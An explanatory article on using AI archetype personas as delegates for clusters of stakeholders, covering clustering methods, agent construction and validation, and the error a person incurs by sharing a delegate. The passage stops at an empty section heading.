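# Archetype personas as AI delegates for groups of stakeholders

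## What is an archetype persona, and why would one stand in for a person?

An archetype persona (archetype for short) is an AI agent that expresses the typical preferences of a cluster of people, meaning a group whose recorded preferences are more like each other's than like other people's. The agent is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of writing, and it works from a description of the cluster's views. It can answer questions, argue, vote or bargain in line with that description. Researchers mostly use such agents to simulate opinion. A more ambitious use is to make the archetype a delegate for every member of its cluster, so that a handful of agents speak for thousands of people, though they represent each person only approximately.

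A town council might want to close some residential streets to through traffic. If the plan affects 4,000 residents and 40 come to the evening meeting, the council will hear from those 40. The people who stay home might include a nurse who drives to night shifts, a father whose child has asthma, and many people who have only a mild opinion and other things to do. Could the council also hear from the other 3,960 in a usable form?

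### Terms

All 4,000 residents are stakeholders, because the decision affects them and their preferences ought to count in it. So are the taxi drivers who use the streets as a short cut but live elsewhere. If an agent acts for the nurse, she is its principal. The agent is her delegate if it follows her preferences, and her trustee if it acts on its own judgement of her interests. If she wants the streets open, a delegate argues for that, even where the evidence suggests that closure would suit her better. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes these two terms from theories of political representation and applies them to language models. It points out that most existing research has tested models only as delegates, by measuring how well they reproduce the preferences that individuals express.

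"Persona" is the broadest of these terms. It means a described character and, in current AI research, usually also the agent created by giving a model that description. A digital twin is a persona that models one person. An archetype models a cluster of people, and developers can adjust it to fit an individual. For example, the nurse may share her cluster's dislike of detours but care more about early buses than most of its members do. An archetype that hasn't been adjusted is called a base persona.

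A demographic persona differs from an archetype, which represents a cluster of people who agree, whatever their age. The persona "a woman over 60 from the north of the town" covers people who may disagree about everything to do with traffic. Most of the published evidence comes from twins of individuals or from demographic personas, so it applies only partly to archetypes.

### From software design to politics

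Personas began as a tool for designers. Alan Cooper, who popularised them in his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, wanted software teams to design for invented users with definite goals. *Goal-directed Design and the Personas Method* quotes a description of them as "hypothetical archetypes of actual users". In *The Origin of Personas*, Cooper recalls that a few interviews showed him three distinct groups of users, who differed in goals, tasks and skill. He wrote one character for each group. Chuck used ready-made report templates, Cynthia also wrote her own and passed them on to Chuck, and Rob was the IT manager who supported them.

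The basic method for making archetypes is still to find the groups and then write one character for each. The Chuck persona helped designers keep a kind of user in mind, but it was never used to cast votes. If it was slightly wrong, the real users got a slightly worse program.

Good personas also took a lot of work to make. Shin, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Human–AI Workflows for Generating Personas*, cite experience at Microsoft, where some personas looked like the product of a committee and had little connection to user data. They then tested how much of the work the language model GPT-4 could do from survey answers. The personas were most statistically representative when human experts grouped the answers, with the help of clustering software, and the model only wrote up each group. Each persona described a group of like-minded people, so the finding applies fairly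 directly to archetypes. However, the study tested personas as summaries for designers, which is a less demanding role than speaking for the respondents.

Policymakers have also adopted personas. Amin, Salminen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) in Human-Computer Interaction*, see them as a way to bring marginalised communities to the attention of decision-makers, since a model can write additional personas in minutes. They also report that models tend to make reality look better than it is, which ought to worry any council. In personas for a water crisis in Iztapalapa, a district of Mexico City, the model understated serious problems such as the hijacking of water trucks.

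The political version of the idea began separately in 2018, when the physicist César Hidalgo proposed in a TED talk that each citizen should train a software agent to vote on legislation. He argued that direct democracy fails, however easy voting is, because no citizen could study every bill. The 114th United States Congress considered more than 6,000 bills in the House and more than 3,000 in the Senate. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo adds the example of Decide Madrid, a platform on which residents could allocate EUR 30 million of public investment in its last round. Only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. His proposal would create a senate with as many senators as citizens, each representing one person. People could leave their agent on autopilot, have it ask before every vote, or choose something in between.

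Hidalgo thought that the software of the time was not ready for this. Language models have since removed part of the obstacle, because they can read a policy proposal and respond in the voice of a person described to them. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea on Brazilian volunteers' choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the 2022 programmes of the two main presidential candidates. Models trained on these data predicted further choices better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that everyone on the left or right backs every proposal of their own side's candidate. The models acted as digital twins of individuals, while the bundle rule resembles a very crude scheme with two archetypes. Its poorer performance suggests that groups should not be drawn too coarsely, but does not show how a larger number of clusters, drawn from the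 preferences themselves, would have done.

### One agent for everyone, one per cluster, one per person

The council could set up a single agent to speak for the whole town, or it could give every resident an agent. Archetypes are an option between these two. The table shows roughly what each design requires in the traffic case, with eight clusters as an arbitrary example.

| Design | Data | Agents to run | Attention from each resident |
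|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | Overall figures, or none | 1 | None |
| One per cluster | Full answers from a sample, a few answers from everyone else | 8 | A few questions and a look at the result |
| One per person | An interview or a long record for everyone | 4,000 | An interview, then regular corrections |

A single agent costs little and requires no effort from residents, but it has to give one answer where the residents have several. Most recent proposals therefore give each person their own agent. Gwern (2026) wants highly personal models, "guardian angels", that emulate one user's values and preferences in order to amplify that user. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, describes a "personal advocate" that negotiates for its principal all day. (Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity.) One of his examples resembles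 the council's scheme. The advocate of a parent whose child has asthma sets a high price on diesel fumes in their street, and a delivery truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. Taxis pay a fee to cut through, and verified emergencies pass free.

For high volumes, Krier suggests that "hierarchical agents could aggregate at neighborhood or city levels", but he leaves most of their design open. He does sketch one arrangement in which homeowners pool their agents into a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept from a developer, and the software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every owner still needs an agent, because the group's position is built from individual ones. An archetype instead starts with a profile of the group and uses it to represent each member. It therefore fails when members differ from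 the profile, whereas the club fails when they enter false figures.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, proposes a "representative agent" that models a stakeholder's preferences, goals and values and recognises when to ask the person for clarification. It calls this agent a delegate, but it also wants the agent to ensure that other AI systems act in the person's best interest, which is closer to a trustee's task. It tests models by having them predict the answers of demographic segments and comparing the predictions with surveys of thousands of people across 70 countries. Accurate predictions would show that a model can predict what a demographic group tends to think, but much less about whether it can predict the views of a particular person or of a cluster that cuts across demographic lines. The organisation also hopes to develop agents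 that represent a person's community. This is consistent with the concept of a delegate, who can act for a coalition as well as for one principal, even if the coalition exists only until the council has voted.

There is still little experience with giving each person their own agent. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a public platform they launched in 2026. Each user's agent interviews them, stores what it learns, joins discussions where it is confident it can represent them, and ranks possible consensus statements. Users can return at any time to edit what their agent put forward. Getting them to return proved at least as hard as representing individuals and combining their views faithfully. To bring users back, the developers tried emails highlighting the position each user was most likely to dispute. Without users' corrections, they warn,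 an agent comes to reflect the company that built its underlying model, and everyone's agents start to sound alike.

If that is right, 4,000 neglected agents may be little more than 4,000 copies of one agent. Hidalgo similarly observes that if every digital twin in his own scheme copied the vote of the local member of Congress, the result would be exactly today's system. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how finely a scheme represents people. The number of different views the agents hold and the amount of real evidence supporting each view matter more.

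Some research on deliberation already uses one agent per cluster. For each topic, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses five generated personas to cover the clusters' viewpoints. To check the personas, a model reads each description and infers which considerations such a person would put first. Each discussion group then has five agents, one for each persona, so that every group contains the full spread of views. This is very close to the archetype idea, except that the agents have no principals. Gudiño-Rosero describes a related approach, digital twins of Swiss political parties that consist of several agents, each modelling one lawmaker. He notes that developers can check a personal twin against what its principal says, while a collective twin must also preserve the disagreements inside the group. Unlike a party, which has a record and a membership list, a cluster may include residents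 who do not know that they belong to it.

### The case for sharing a delegate

The best argument for archetypes is that they could help represent people who have said little. Suppose the nurse once answered two questions on a council form. Her digital twin would have to fill in the rest, and a language model tends to do that from its training data, using what people like her have supposedly written. An archetype can draw on the full answers of residents who agreed with her on those two questions. Ideally, a few answers are enough to place someone in a group, since three clean yes-or-no questions can tell eight groups apart (2³ = 8). Real answers are noisy, so a real questionnaire would need to be longer, though still far shorter than an interview. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier work in which models predicted individuals' survey answers more accurately,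 and with less bias, when they had more personal context. Twins are therefore probably weakest where that context is missing. Those results are about individuals, so they don't show whether archetypes do better in that situation.

An archetype might also represent people who never take part. Low and Duys built their platform with absent people in mind, but a person still has to sit through the interview. If the council has no answers at all from a resident, it can only assign him to a cluster by his age, address or car ownership, and the archetype becomes a demographic guess. People who ignore council surveys may also differ systematically from people who complete them.

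Archetype personas have a partial privacy advantage over personal agents. The council would not have to keep 4,000 detailed profiles, and it could delete most individual answers after forming the clusters. But once it adjusts a base persona to the nurse, it again holds a profile of the nurse. Supporters of personal agents also propose ways to protect privacy. Krier points to cryptographic methods that pass on preferences without revealing the underlying data, and Hidalgo would have people store their own data and send the algorithms to it.

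Cost is the most obvious argument for archetypes, but it may also be the one that weakens most over time. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) generates a large, varied pool of agents, then uses a regression with a penalty that pushes most of their weights to zero, leaving a small set whose combined answers match those of a real population. On 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, a large US survey, this cost about 0.8 US dollars per survey and needed no sensitive demographic data. The method fits the totals and doesn't assign agents to particular respondents, so the figure covers only part of what a scheme with delegates would have to do. If agents talk in pairs, eight archetypes form 28 pairs, while 4,000 personal agents form almost 8 million. But Krier expects the price of running agents to fall towards zero, and suggests public vouchers for those who cannot pay in the meantime. If he is right,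 the case for archetypes will have to rest on the attention they save, because the nurse will still have little free time.

### Simulating, advising, deciding

How accurate an archetype has to be depends on what it is used for. A researcher who simulates opinion needs accurate totals, and errors about individuals can cancel out. Suppose that 2,000 residents favour the closure and 2,000 oppose it, and that the agents misjudge one person in five on each side. They count 400 supporters as opponents and 400 opponents as supporters, so the forecast is still correct at 2,000 to 2,000, although the agents have misjudged 800 people. *Prompts to Proxies* aims at this kind of accuracy, which is often enough for a survey.

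Advising decision-makers is more demanding. A councillor who consults the archetypes before a meeting wants to know which objections to expect and what would resolve them. The Collective Intelligence Project imagines a similar use, in which legislators have a detailed map of the conditions under which their constituents would accept a phase-out of petrol cars. If the agents confuse two neighbours with each other, it does little harm here. It is much worse if they miss a viewpoint, because the councillor can hardly ask about an objection that nobody has raised. Still, a human makes the decision and can discount the advice.

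That safeguard disappears when an agent's actions are binding. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes agents that represent shareholders' preferences at scale, and Krier's advocates would make contracts that courts enforce. The perfect forecast above would be a serious failure here, because 800 residents' votes would have been cast for the wrong side. Better prediction would not be enough either. Low and Duys accept that an agent may predict a person's preferences correctly and still have no mandate from that person to act on them. Hidalgo avoided this problem in the trials he recommended, where each twin's decisions would be private and unofficial and would not affect policy.

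## How are archetypes built from people's preferences?

An archetype represents people only as well as its builders have grouped them. Most schemes follow the same six steps. Builders collect people's answers, represent each person as a list of numbers, sort the people into clusters, choose the number of clusters, create an agent for each cluster, and check that each agent expresses its cluster's views. Early mistakes are hard to repair because an agent may reproduce its cluster's opinions perfectly and still misrepresent a resident placed in the wrong cluster.

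A simpler example than the traffic dispute is a smaller town whose 100 residents each score two proposals from 0 to 10: more spending on buses, and step-free access to public buildings (ramps and lifts where there are now only stairs). With the bus score listed first, 48 residents are at (2, 2) and want little of either. Another 44 are at (8, 2), so they want better buses but not step-free access. The last 8 are at (5, 9) and care moderately about buses and very much about step-free access.

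If the council places one archetype at each of the three points, every resident has an agent whose scores equal their own. Real opinions are more scattered and cover more than two questions, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

### From answers to numbers

Archetypes can be built from different kinds of data. On Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Surveys produce multiple-choice answers, and interviews produce text.

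Builders then represent each person as a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. In the example town, the vector is the two scores. *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2025) puts ordered survey answers on a scale from −1 to 1. For free text, builders usually have a language model compute an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that is similar for passages with similar meanings. *On the stability of the Brazilian presidential regime* (2020) describes each member of the Chamber of Deputies by how much they agreed with every other member, so two deputies are similar if they have the same allies and opponents.

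The choice of questions strongly affects the clusters. The squared distance between a resident at (5, 9) and one at (8, 2) is 3² + 7² = 58, and ramps account for 49 of that. If the council had asked nine similar questions about buses and only one about ramps, the squared distance would be 9 × 3² + 7² = 130, still with only 49 from ramps. The clusters would then depend mostly on buses, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

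Missing answers are another problem, since hardly anyone votes on every statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, so a person who has voted on few statements may look more moderate than they are. Polis also leaves anyone with fewer than seven votes out of the grouping. That is reasonable for a map of opinion, but the nurse with her two answers would have no cluster, and helping people like her is the best reason to use archetypes.

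### Sorting people into clusters

The usual method is k-means, where k is the number of clusters. The Brazilian study sets out the steps:

1. Pick k people at random and use their positions as the first centroids.
2. Assign everyone to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average position of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centroids barely move.

These steps reduce the sum of squared distances between people and their centroids:

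Σ over clusters c, Σ over people i in c, of ‖xᵢ − μ_c‖²

Here xᵢ is person i's vector and μ_c is the centroid of cluster c. *Voter Coalitions and democracy in Decentralized Finance* (2022) uses this objective to find blocs of voters in MakerDAO, an online financial organisation whose token holders vote on its policies. The procedure does not always find the best grouping, so analysts normally run it from several starting points.

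K-medoids replaces the average with a real person. It minimises

Σ over clusters c, Σ over people i in c, of d(xᵢ, m_c)

where d is the distance between two people and m_c, the medoid, has to be a member of the cluster. The difference is easy to see if the town can afford only one archetype. The centroid of all 100 residents is (4.88, 2.56), which means lukewarm about buses and cool about ramps. Only eight residents are lukewarm about buses, and they are the same eight who care most about ramps, so nobody in the town holds this combination of views. The medoid is a resident at (2, 2). The average distance from the residents to this person is 3.25, slightly less than the 3.32 to the centroid. A medoid at least has a coherent set of opinions that somebody really holds, although 52 residents would still have a delegate with someone else's.

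Evidence that medoids make good representatives comes mainly from a different field. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) clustered 25 language models by how they reasoned and let one medoid from each of three clusters vote on forecasting questions. The three predicted better than a vote of all 25, with 88 per cent fewer model calls. Picking the most dissimilar models did not reliably help. But residents' preferences can't be scored as right or wrong the way forecasts can. The study also gave each cluster one vote regardless of size, which makes sense if many similar models repeat each other's errors. In the town, that rule would give a cluster of 8 residents the same weight as a cluster of 48.

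### How Polis does it

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) presents the Polis platform as a way to scale up deliberation by mapping opinion. The platform first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, and keeps only two of them. Each participant becomes a dot on a flat map, where people who tend to agree are closer together, according to *PCA*, an explanatory page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind the platform. K-means then groups participants by their positions on this map rather than by the votes themselves.

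Polis recalculates as votes arrive during a consultation, each time starting from the previous axes and centroids. The first calculation has a random starting point. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, tested whether this affects the groups and found that six different starts gave identical results in 97.8 per cent of cases. The random start therefore has little effect, but the method could still produce the same poor grouping every time.

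The map is probably the weak point. In the MakerDAO data, the researchers had to keep 115 components to preserve 95 per cent of the variation in votes. A town's public consultation would give a different figure from these polls of token holders, but two dimensions can clearly leave out a lot. If the council asked fifty questions and eight residents stood apart on only one of them, their disagreement might not appear on the map. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* adds that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data, and questions whether the k-means objective is suitable for supporting deliberation. It points to "fair clustering" methods, which build representation into the objective. The developers, the Computational Democracy Project, also accept in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect such groups.

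Polis uses its groups to show participants how opinions are distributed, and nobody votes on a group's behalf. A council that turned the same groups into delegates would rely on them for much more, because each delegate would vote on its group's behalf.

### Why not group people by age or address?

Demographic groups are easy to form because the council already knows everyone's age and address, and they work well if people of the same age want the same things. Suppose instead that 30 of the town's residents are over 65, with 15 at (2, 2), 11 at (8, 2) and 4 at (5, 9). Their average is about (4.6, 2.9), while the average of the 70 younger residents is (5.0, 2.4). The council would get an "older resident" and a "younger resident" who nearly agree with each other and resemble nobody in the town. Clustering residents by their scores would have found all three groups without using their ages.

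A cluster built from preferences may well turn out to consist mostly of old or left-wing people. Nguyen and colleagues built their agents without information on party or ideology, yet the people nearest to two of the agents had distinct mixes of both. Members are still grouped by their answers, so a young resident who gave the same answers as a mostly old cluster belongs in it. But such clusters cannot include a resident who has answered nothing.

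### How many clusters?

K-means needs to know the number of clusters in advance. The most common way to choose it is the silhouette score. For each person, let a be the average distance to the other members of their own cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The person's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the analyst picks the k with the highest average. With three clusters in the example town, a is 0 for everyone, so the average is a perfect 1. The Computational Democracy Project uses this method in Polis. *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (2026), a study of factions in online organisations that decide by token vote, tried two to five clusters for each proposal and ended up with two for the one it shows in detail.

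The silhouette score can never favour a single cluster, because calculating b requires a second one. Even a town in near agreement would appear to have factions. The gap statistic avoids this by comparing the clusters with those found in random data that has no groups. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) applied it to dozens of participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, and found anywhere from one to seven clusters. A council therefore cannot copy the number from a neighbouring town, or even from its own last consultation.

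Some designs fix the size of the groups instead. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) criticizes k-means for often producing uneven groups or leaving out outliers, and instead cuts the opinion map into equal "pizza slices". The slices are used to form discussion groups of like-minded people, for which similar sizes are practical. Equal slices would be a bad way to assign delegates, though. In the example town, three equal groups would have 33 or 34 members each, so even if the eight supporters of ramps stayed together, they would share their archetype with at least 25 people who want few ramps or none.

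These scores all measure how cleanly the data split into groups. A council cares more about how far residents' preferences are from those of their delegate, and it could keep adding archetypes until that distance is acceptable. With only two archetypes, for example, the eight would have to share a delegate with people who disagree with them.

### From a cluster to an agent

A cluster is only a set of numbers. Builders can turn it into an agent by writing a description of it, giving the model a real member's answers as examples, or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further to change its internal parameters.

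A written description is the easiest to inspect. A resident at (8, 2) can read "wants more frequent buses and sees little need for ramps" and object if it is wrong. But the writer, whether a person or a model, may add things that are not in the data. For example, the builders of the Moltbook personas gave each one an age, a gender and an occupation, though the posts behind them came from software agents, which have none of these. In a town, an invented age could lead the model to answer new questions from a stereotype.

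Using real answers avoids much of this. The prompt contains a few questions with one resident's answers, and the model has to answer the next question as that resident would. Because the answers are unedited, they keep combinations of views that look odd to outsiders. However, the agent also picks up personal quirks that the rest of the cluster may not share, and the council has to keep one resident's answers on file to represent many others. A medoid is by definition close to the other members of its cluster, so some designs add outliers as separate agents.

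Fine-tuning can use far more data than fits in a prompt, but residents cannot read the result, and updating it takes another round of training. *Prompts to Proxies* compares a model fine-tuned on about 8,400 survey entries from 46 countries with prompted agents that used fewer than 190 entries from each of three places. On questions about politics, which neither had trained on, the fine-tuned model came somewhat closer to the real spread of answers (0.78 against 0.71 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match), but the prompted agents identified the most popular answer at least as often. Both methods were meant to match whole populations, so the result is only weak evidence about clusters. Still, it suggests that a council with a few hundred answers need not start with fine-tuning.

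Whichever way the builders choose, they end up with a base persona. Adjusting it to one member is a separate task.

### Choosing agents by the representation gap

Clustering sorts people first and makes agents afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues work in the other direction: they consider a large number of possible agents and look for the set that leaves people closest to at least one of them. Their measure is the representation gap,

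g(L) = (1/N) × Σ over people h of min over agents l in L of dist(h, l)

where N is the number of people and L is the set of agents. For each person, take the distance to the nearest agent, then average over everyone. Three archetypes give the example town a gap of 0, and the best single resident gives 3.25.

An agent's vector comes from its answers to the same questions, so the distance depends on how the agent behaves, which is an important advantage over clustering alone. If a prompt says "wants better buses" and the model still answers 5, the distance will reflect the mismatch.

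Each agent is a language model with K real question-and-answer pairs in its prompt. With 500 respondents and 40 questions, there are 20,000 pairs and about 1.3 trillion possible agents when K is 3. Finding the best set is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, so the researchers use shortcuts. In one, they make an agent for each person from a few of that person's answers, then choose from this pool of agents. They either pick the answers at random or look for those that make the agent behave most like the person. In another, they build each agent one answer at a time and may mix answers from different people.

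The selection is greedy, so each round adds the agent that reduces the gap most. In the example town, it starts with (2, 2). Adding (8, 2) next would cut the residents' total distance by 44 × 6 = 264, while adding (5, 9) would cut it by only about 61. The selection therefore adds the bus supporters' agent second and the agent for the group of eight last.

Greedy selection has a mathematical guarantee because the benefit of each new agent shrinks as the set grows, a property known as submodularity. The guarantee concerns the reduction in the gap, f(L) = D − g(L), where D is a constant larger than any possible distance between a person and an agent. If the algorithm can choose from all possible agents, f is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best achievable value. If it chooses from a pool with one agent per person, the guarantee becomes

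f(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × (γ × f(best) − ρ)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, compares the best set of real people with the best set of all possible agents. The term ρ is the largest distance between a person and the agent made from their answers.

The 63 per cent guarantee is weaker than it seems. On two scales from 0 to 10, the largest possible distance is about 14.1, so we can set D to 15. A perfect set of three archetypes then has f = 15, but the guarantee only requires 9.5, which allows a gap of 5.5 points. A single archetype at (2, 2) already does better than that, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

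The first of three datasets held the answers of 50 school students to 40 maths questions. The second held the answers of 500 respondents to 77 questions from a US political survey. In the third, 100 simulated annotators described the emotions that 20 paintings evoked. These annotators were language models with assigned personalities, used because no suitable data on individual people existed. The researchers used about half of the questions or paintings in each dataset to build the agents and kept the rest for testing.

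On the unseen half, the agents chosen from the one-per-person pool, with carefully selected answers, had a smaller gap than the strongest baseline in all three datasets. The researchers then repeated the student test with six other models. The table gives the results for three of them, with ten agents and three examples in each prompt. Each figure is the average share of new questions that the student or the nearest agent, but not both, answered correctly.

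| How the agents were made | Phi-4 (14B) | Gemma-3 (27B) | Llama-3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| k-medoids clusters, then random answers from members | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| One agent per student, then greedy selection | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Built one answer at a time | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Building agents one answer at a time beat every baseline on all six models, though often only slightly. An error of 0.30 still means that a student and the nearest agent differ on 6 of the 20 test questions. The formula also picks each student's nearest agent using the same test answers it scores. A council would have to assign the nurse to an archetype before a new question comes up, so with the same agents her error could not be smaller.

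On the main tests, k-medoids was no better than choosing agents at random. This baseline built each prompt from a few answers drawn at random from different members of the cluster, rather than from the medoid's own answers, so one prompt could mix the views of several people. The result shows that good clusters are not enough if the agents are built from them carelessly, but it does not show that clustering fails.

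The agents reproduced some group patterns on new questions. One represented students who were good at mental multiplication but weak at fractions and negative numbers, and its answers showed a similar profile. One of the political agents chose options typical of Democrats 53 per cent of the time and of Republicans 33 per cent, close to the mix among the people nearest to it. The researchers picked out these agents as illustrations. Of the work discussed here, this study still comes closest to archetype delegates, because it starts from individual answers and links every person to an agent. On the political survey, selecting an agent took about 197 minutes with carefully chosen examples, which produced better agents, and 3 minutes with random ones.

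### Matching the totals

*Prompts to Proxies* weights a pool of agents to match a population's totals, without linking the agents to individual people. The pool starts from a bank of attributes that might divide people, such as political ideology or attitudes to risk. For each agent, a language model picks values for some of these attributes and writes a coherent profile. The system then measures how varied the agents' answers are. If nearly all the agents answer a question the same way, the system looks for new attributes that might split them. In the main tests, it could create up to 300 agents.

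The weights come from a regression. Let r be the real share of people who chose a given option, and let d_j be 1 if agent j chose it and 0 otherwise. The regression looks for weights w that minimise

Σ over questions and options of (r − Σ over j of w_j × d_j)² + α × Σ over j of |w_j|

The last term is the penalty that leaves only a small set of agents with any weight, and α controls its strength.

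On questions not used in the fitting, the average squared error was 0.014, or roughly 12 percentage points for the share choosing an option. Personas based on US census profiles, weighted the same way, had an error of 0.029. Grouping the profiles with k-means first did not help. The weighting is essential, since simply averaging the agents' answers raised the error from 0.010 to 0.025 on one survey about science.

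In one test, agents generated for the United States and reweighted to fit answers from Hong Kong had a lower overall error for Hong Kong than agents generated for Hong Kong itself. The Hong Kong agents did better on the questions where the two populations differed most. Variety in the pool of agents therefore helps in general, but a pool generated for another population may lack opinions peculiar to the local one.

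The main problem for delegation is that many different sets of agents can produce the same totals. Suppose the council asks the example town two yes-or-no questions, and residents say yes only if their score is above 5. Then 44 per cent want more buses and 8 per cent want ramps. The true groups produce these figures, but so would a town in which 56 per cent want neither, 36 per cent want only buses and 8 per cent want both, and an archetype that wants both would represent no actual resident. More questions make such mistakes less likely, and in simulations the regression recovered small groups when there were enough questions and the right agents were in the pool. The council would still have to assign each resident to an agent, and accurate totals do not show how accurate those assignments would be.

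### Checking the agents

The final step is to check whether an agent expresses its cluster's views rather than the model's own tendencies. Two studies from 2026 give examples of such checks, though neither compared an agent with real people.

In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026) collected 41,300 posts from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. They turned the posts into embeddings and ran k-means with three to eight clusters. Five clusters gave the best silhouette score, 0.62. For each cluster, a language model read the most relevant posts and wrote a persona. The five personas included a "Degen Trader", who chases short-term gains, and an "Existentialist", who looks for meaning.

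The first check compared 62 statements in the personas with the posts. On average, a statement's similarity was 0.71 to posts from its own cluster and 0.35 to posts from the others. The gap is clear, but the test was easy because the model had written the statements from those same posts. The procedure also rewrites the personas if they are too similar. This is useful for a varied discussion, but in a delegate it could exaggerate the differences between two groups of residents.

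Amin and colleagues then had the five personas debate whether AI agents should act without permission, and tried to match each message to its persona by its wording. They matched 33 of 44 messages correctly, compared with about one in five expected from guessing. But only three of the Existentialist's nine messages matched, and most of the others looked like the work of two other personas. In a town, residents in that cluster would have a delegate that argued other people's positions, so a council needs to check the result for each archetype separately. The study also clustered posts rather than their authors, so one author could appear in several clusters. A town would need to assign each resident to a single cluster, or at least have a rule for combining several.

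*Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026) starts instead with attitudes that the researcher has chosen. The study uses an invented Italian town, Montelago, and 120 invented residents with low, medium or high trust in the municipality. Each resident has a background story of about 100 words. One man, for instance, remembers that the municipality left his street half-finished for eight months. The model was given the stories and basic demographic details, but not the trust scores. It then had to rate each resident's trust in the municipality from 1 to 10.

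The answers followed the hidden scores closely, with a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91, though the correlation for one item, on whether residents felt well informed, fell to 0.76 in one setting. So a short description can be enough for an agent's answers to reflect an attitude. The answers preserved the order of the scores better than their level. The high-trust group had hidden scores from 7 to 10, but its average answer was only 7.08. Correlation does not measure this kind of shrinkage, which would matter a good deal in a negotiation, where an archetype for the eight supporters of ramps might ask for 7 instead of 9.

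Degli Esposti also tested how the personas react to news. An announcement of water cuts lowered trust by about 1.65 points, while a notice about a street festival had almost no effect. When one message was repeated 20 times to the same persona, the change in trust had a standard deviation of about 0.77 points, so a council should not rely on a single answer. Two personas from the low-trust group had similar scores but reacted very differently to the water cuts. The text for one ended in resignation and the other's in a public assembly. If real residents differ in the same way, a cluster built on scores alone may contain people who want quite different things from a delegate.

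A vague notice about possible improvements to the water network was meant as mildly good news, but it lowered the personas' trust by half a point. Degli Esposti concludes that the personas exposed a flaw in the message. That is plausible, but the study used only one model and had no real residents to ask, so the drop could equally be a quirk of that model. A council can test more directly whether its archetypes reflect residents by holding back some of the residents' answers when it builds the archetypes, then checking whether each archetype predicts those answers better for its own cluster than for the others.

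## How much does a person lose by sharing a delegate with a cluster?

An archetype can predict its own cluster's answers better than any other cluster's and still be wrong about every member, because members differ from each other. Suppose four residents in one cluster rate increased bus spending at 3, 3, 5 and 5. An archetype that answers 4, their average, is one point off for all of them. If it answers 6, it is three points off for two residents and one point off for the other two.

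### Two sources of error

Statisticians usually square such errors, so a miss of three points counts nine times as much as a miss of one. The mean squared error is 1 if the archetype answers 4, and (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5 if it answers 6. Disagreement among the residents accounts for 1 in both cases. The remaining 4 in the second case comes from the archetype's answer being two points away from their average (2² = 4).

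This split works for any cluster and any persona. Let xᵢ be the score of person i, μ the average of the cluster's N members, and p the persona's answer. Then

xᵢ − p = (xᵢ − μ) + (μ − p)

Squaring this and averaging over the cluster produces a cross term, 2(μ − p) times the average of (xᵢ − μ). That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. What remains is

(1/N) Σ (xᵢ − p)² = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + (μ − p)²

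The mean squared error equals the variance within the cluster plus the squared distance between the persona's answer and the cluster's average. If there are several questions, their errors add up. The identity does not hold exactly for the representation gap, which averages unsquared distances, but the same two causes contribute to it.

More clusters reduce the within-cluster variance, which k-means tries to minimise. In the example town of 100 residents, the variance over both questions is 11.9 with one cluster, 3.9 with the best two and 0 with three. A better language model would not change these figures. It could only bring the persona closer to its cluster's average, for instance by correcting the shrinkage that Degli Esposti found in high-trust personas. More clusters do not reduce the gap between persona and average, and they may widen it, because each average then rests on fewer people's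 answers. If the persona's answers also vary from run to run, that variance adds to the loss.

A mean can also hide large differences between members. With two clusters, the eight supporters of step-free access share an archetype with the 44 bus supporters. Even if that archetype exactly matches the cluster's average, the squared error is about 1.4 for each bus supporter and 41.5 for each step-free access supporter.

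### When views change

The council may collect answers in spring and use the archetypes in autumn. Suppose a fare rise has made all four residents one point less keen on buses, lowering their scores to 2, 2, 4 and 4, but the archetype still answers 4. The mean squared error has doubled to 2. It would also be 2 if one resident in each pair had instead moved up a point and the other down, giving 2, 4, 4 and 6.

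More generally, let τ² be the original variance within the cluster, D the average change in its members' views and δ² the variance of their individual changes around D. If those changes are unrelated to people's original scores, the error becomes

τ² + δ² + (μ + D − p)²

The council can estimate D by surveying a small sample again, and then move the archetype. To find out which residents moved in which direction, it has to ask them. Both kinds of change would also make a digital twin built from the same old answers less accurate, so old data is no reason to prefer an archetype.

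Preferences can also depend on the situation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants brief answers from a chatbot while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. Similarly, the nurse might want the streets open on nights when she works and quiet on Sundays. If the council averages her answers, it will conclude that she has no strong opinion.

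### Finding a person's archetype

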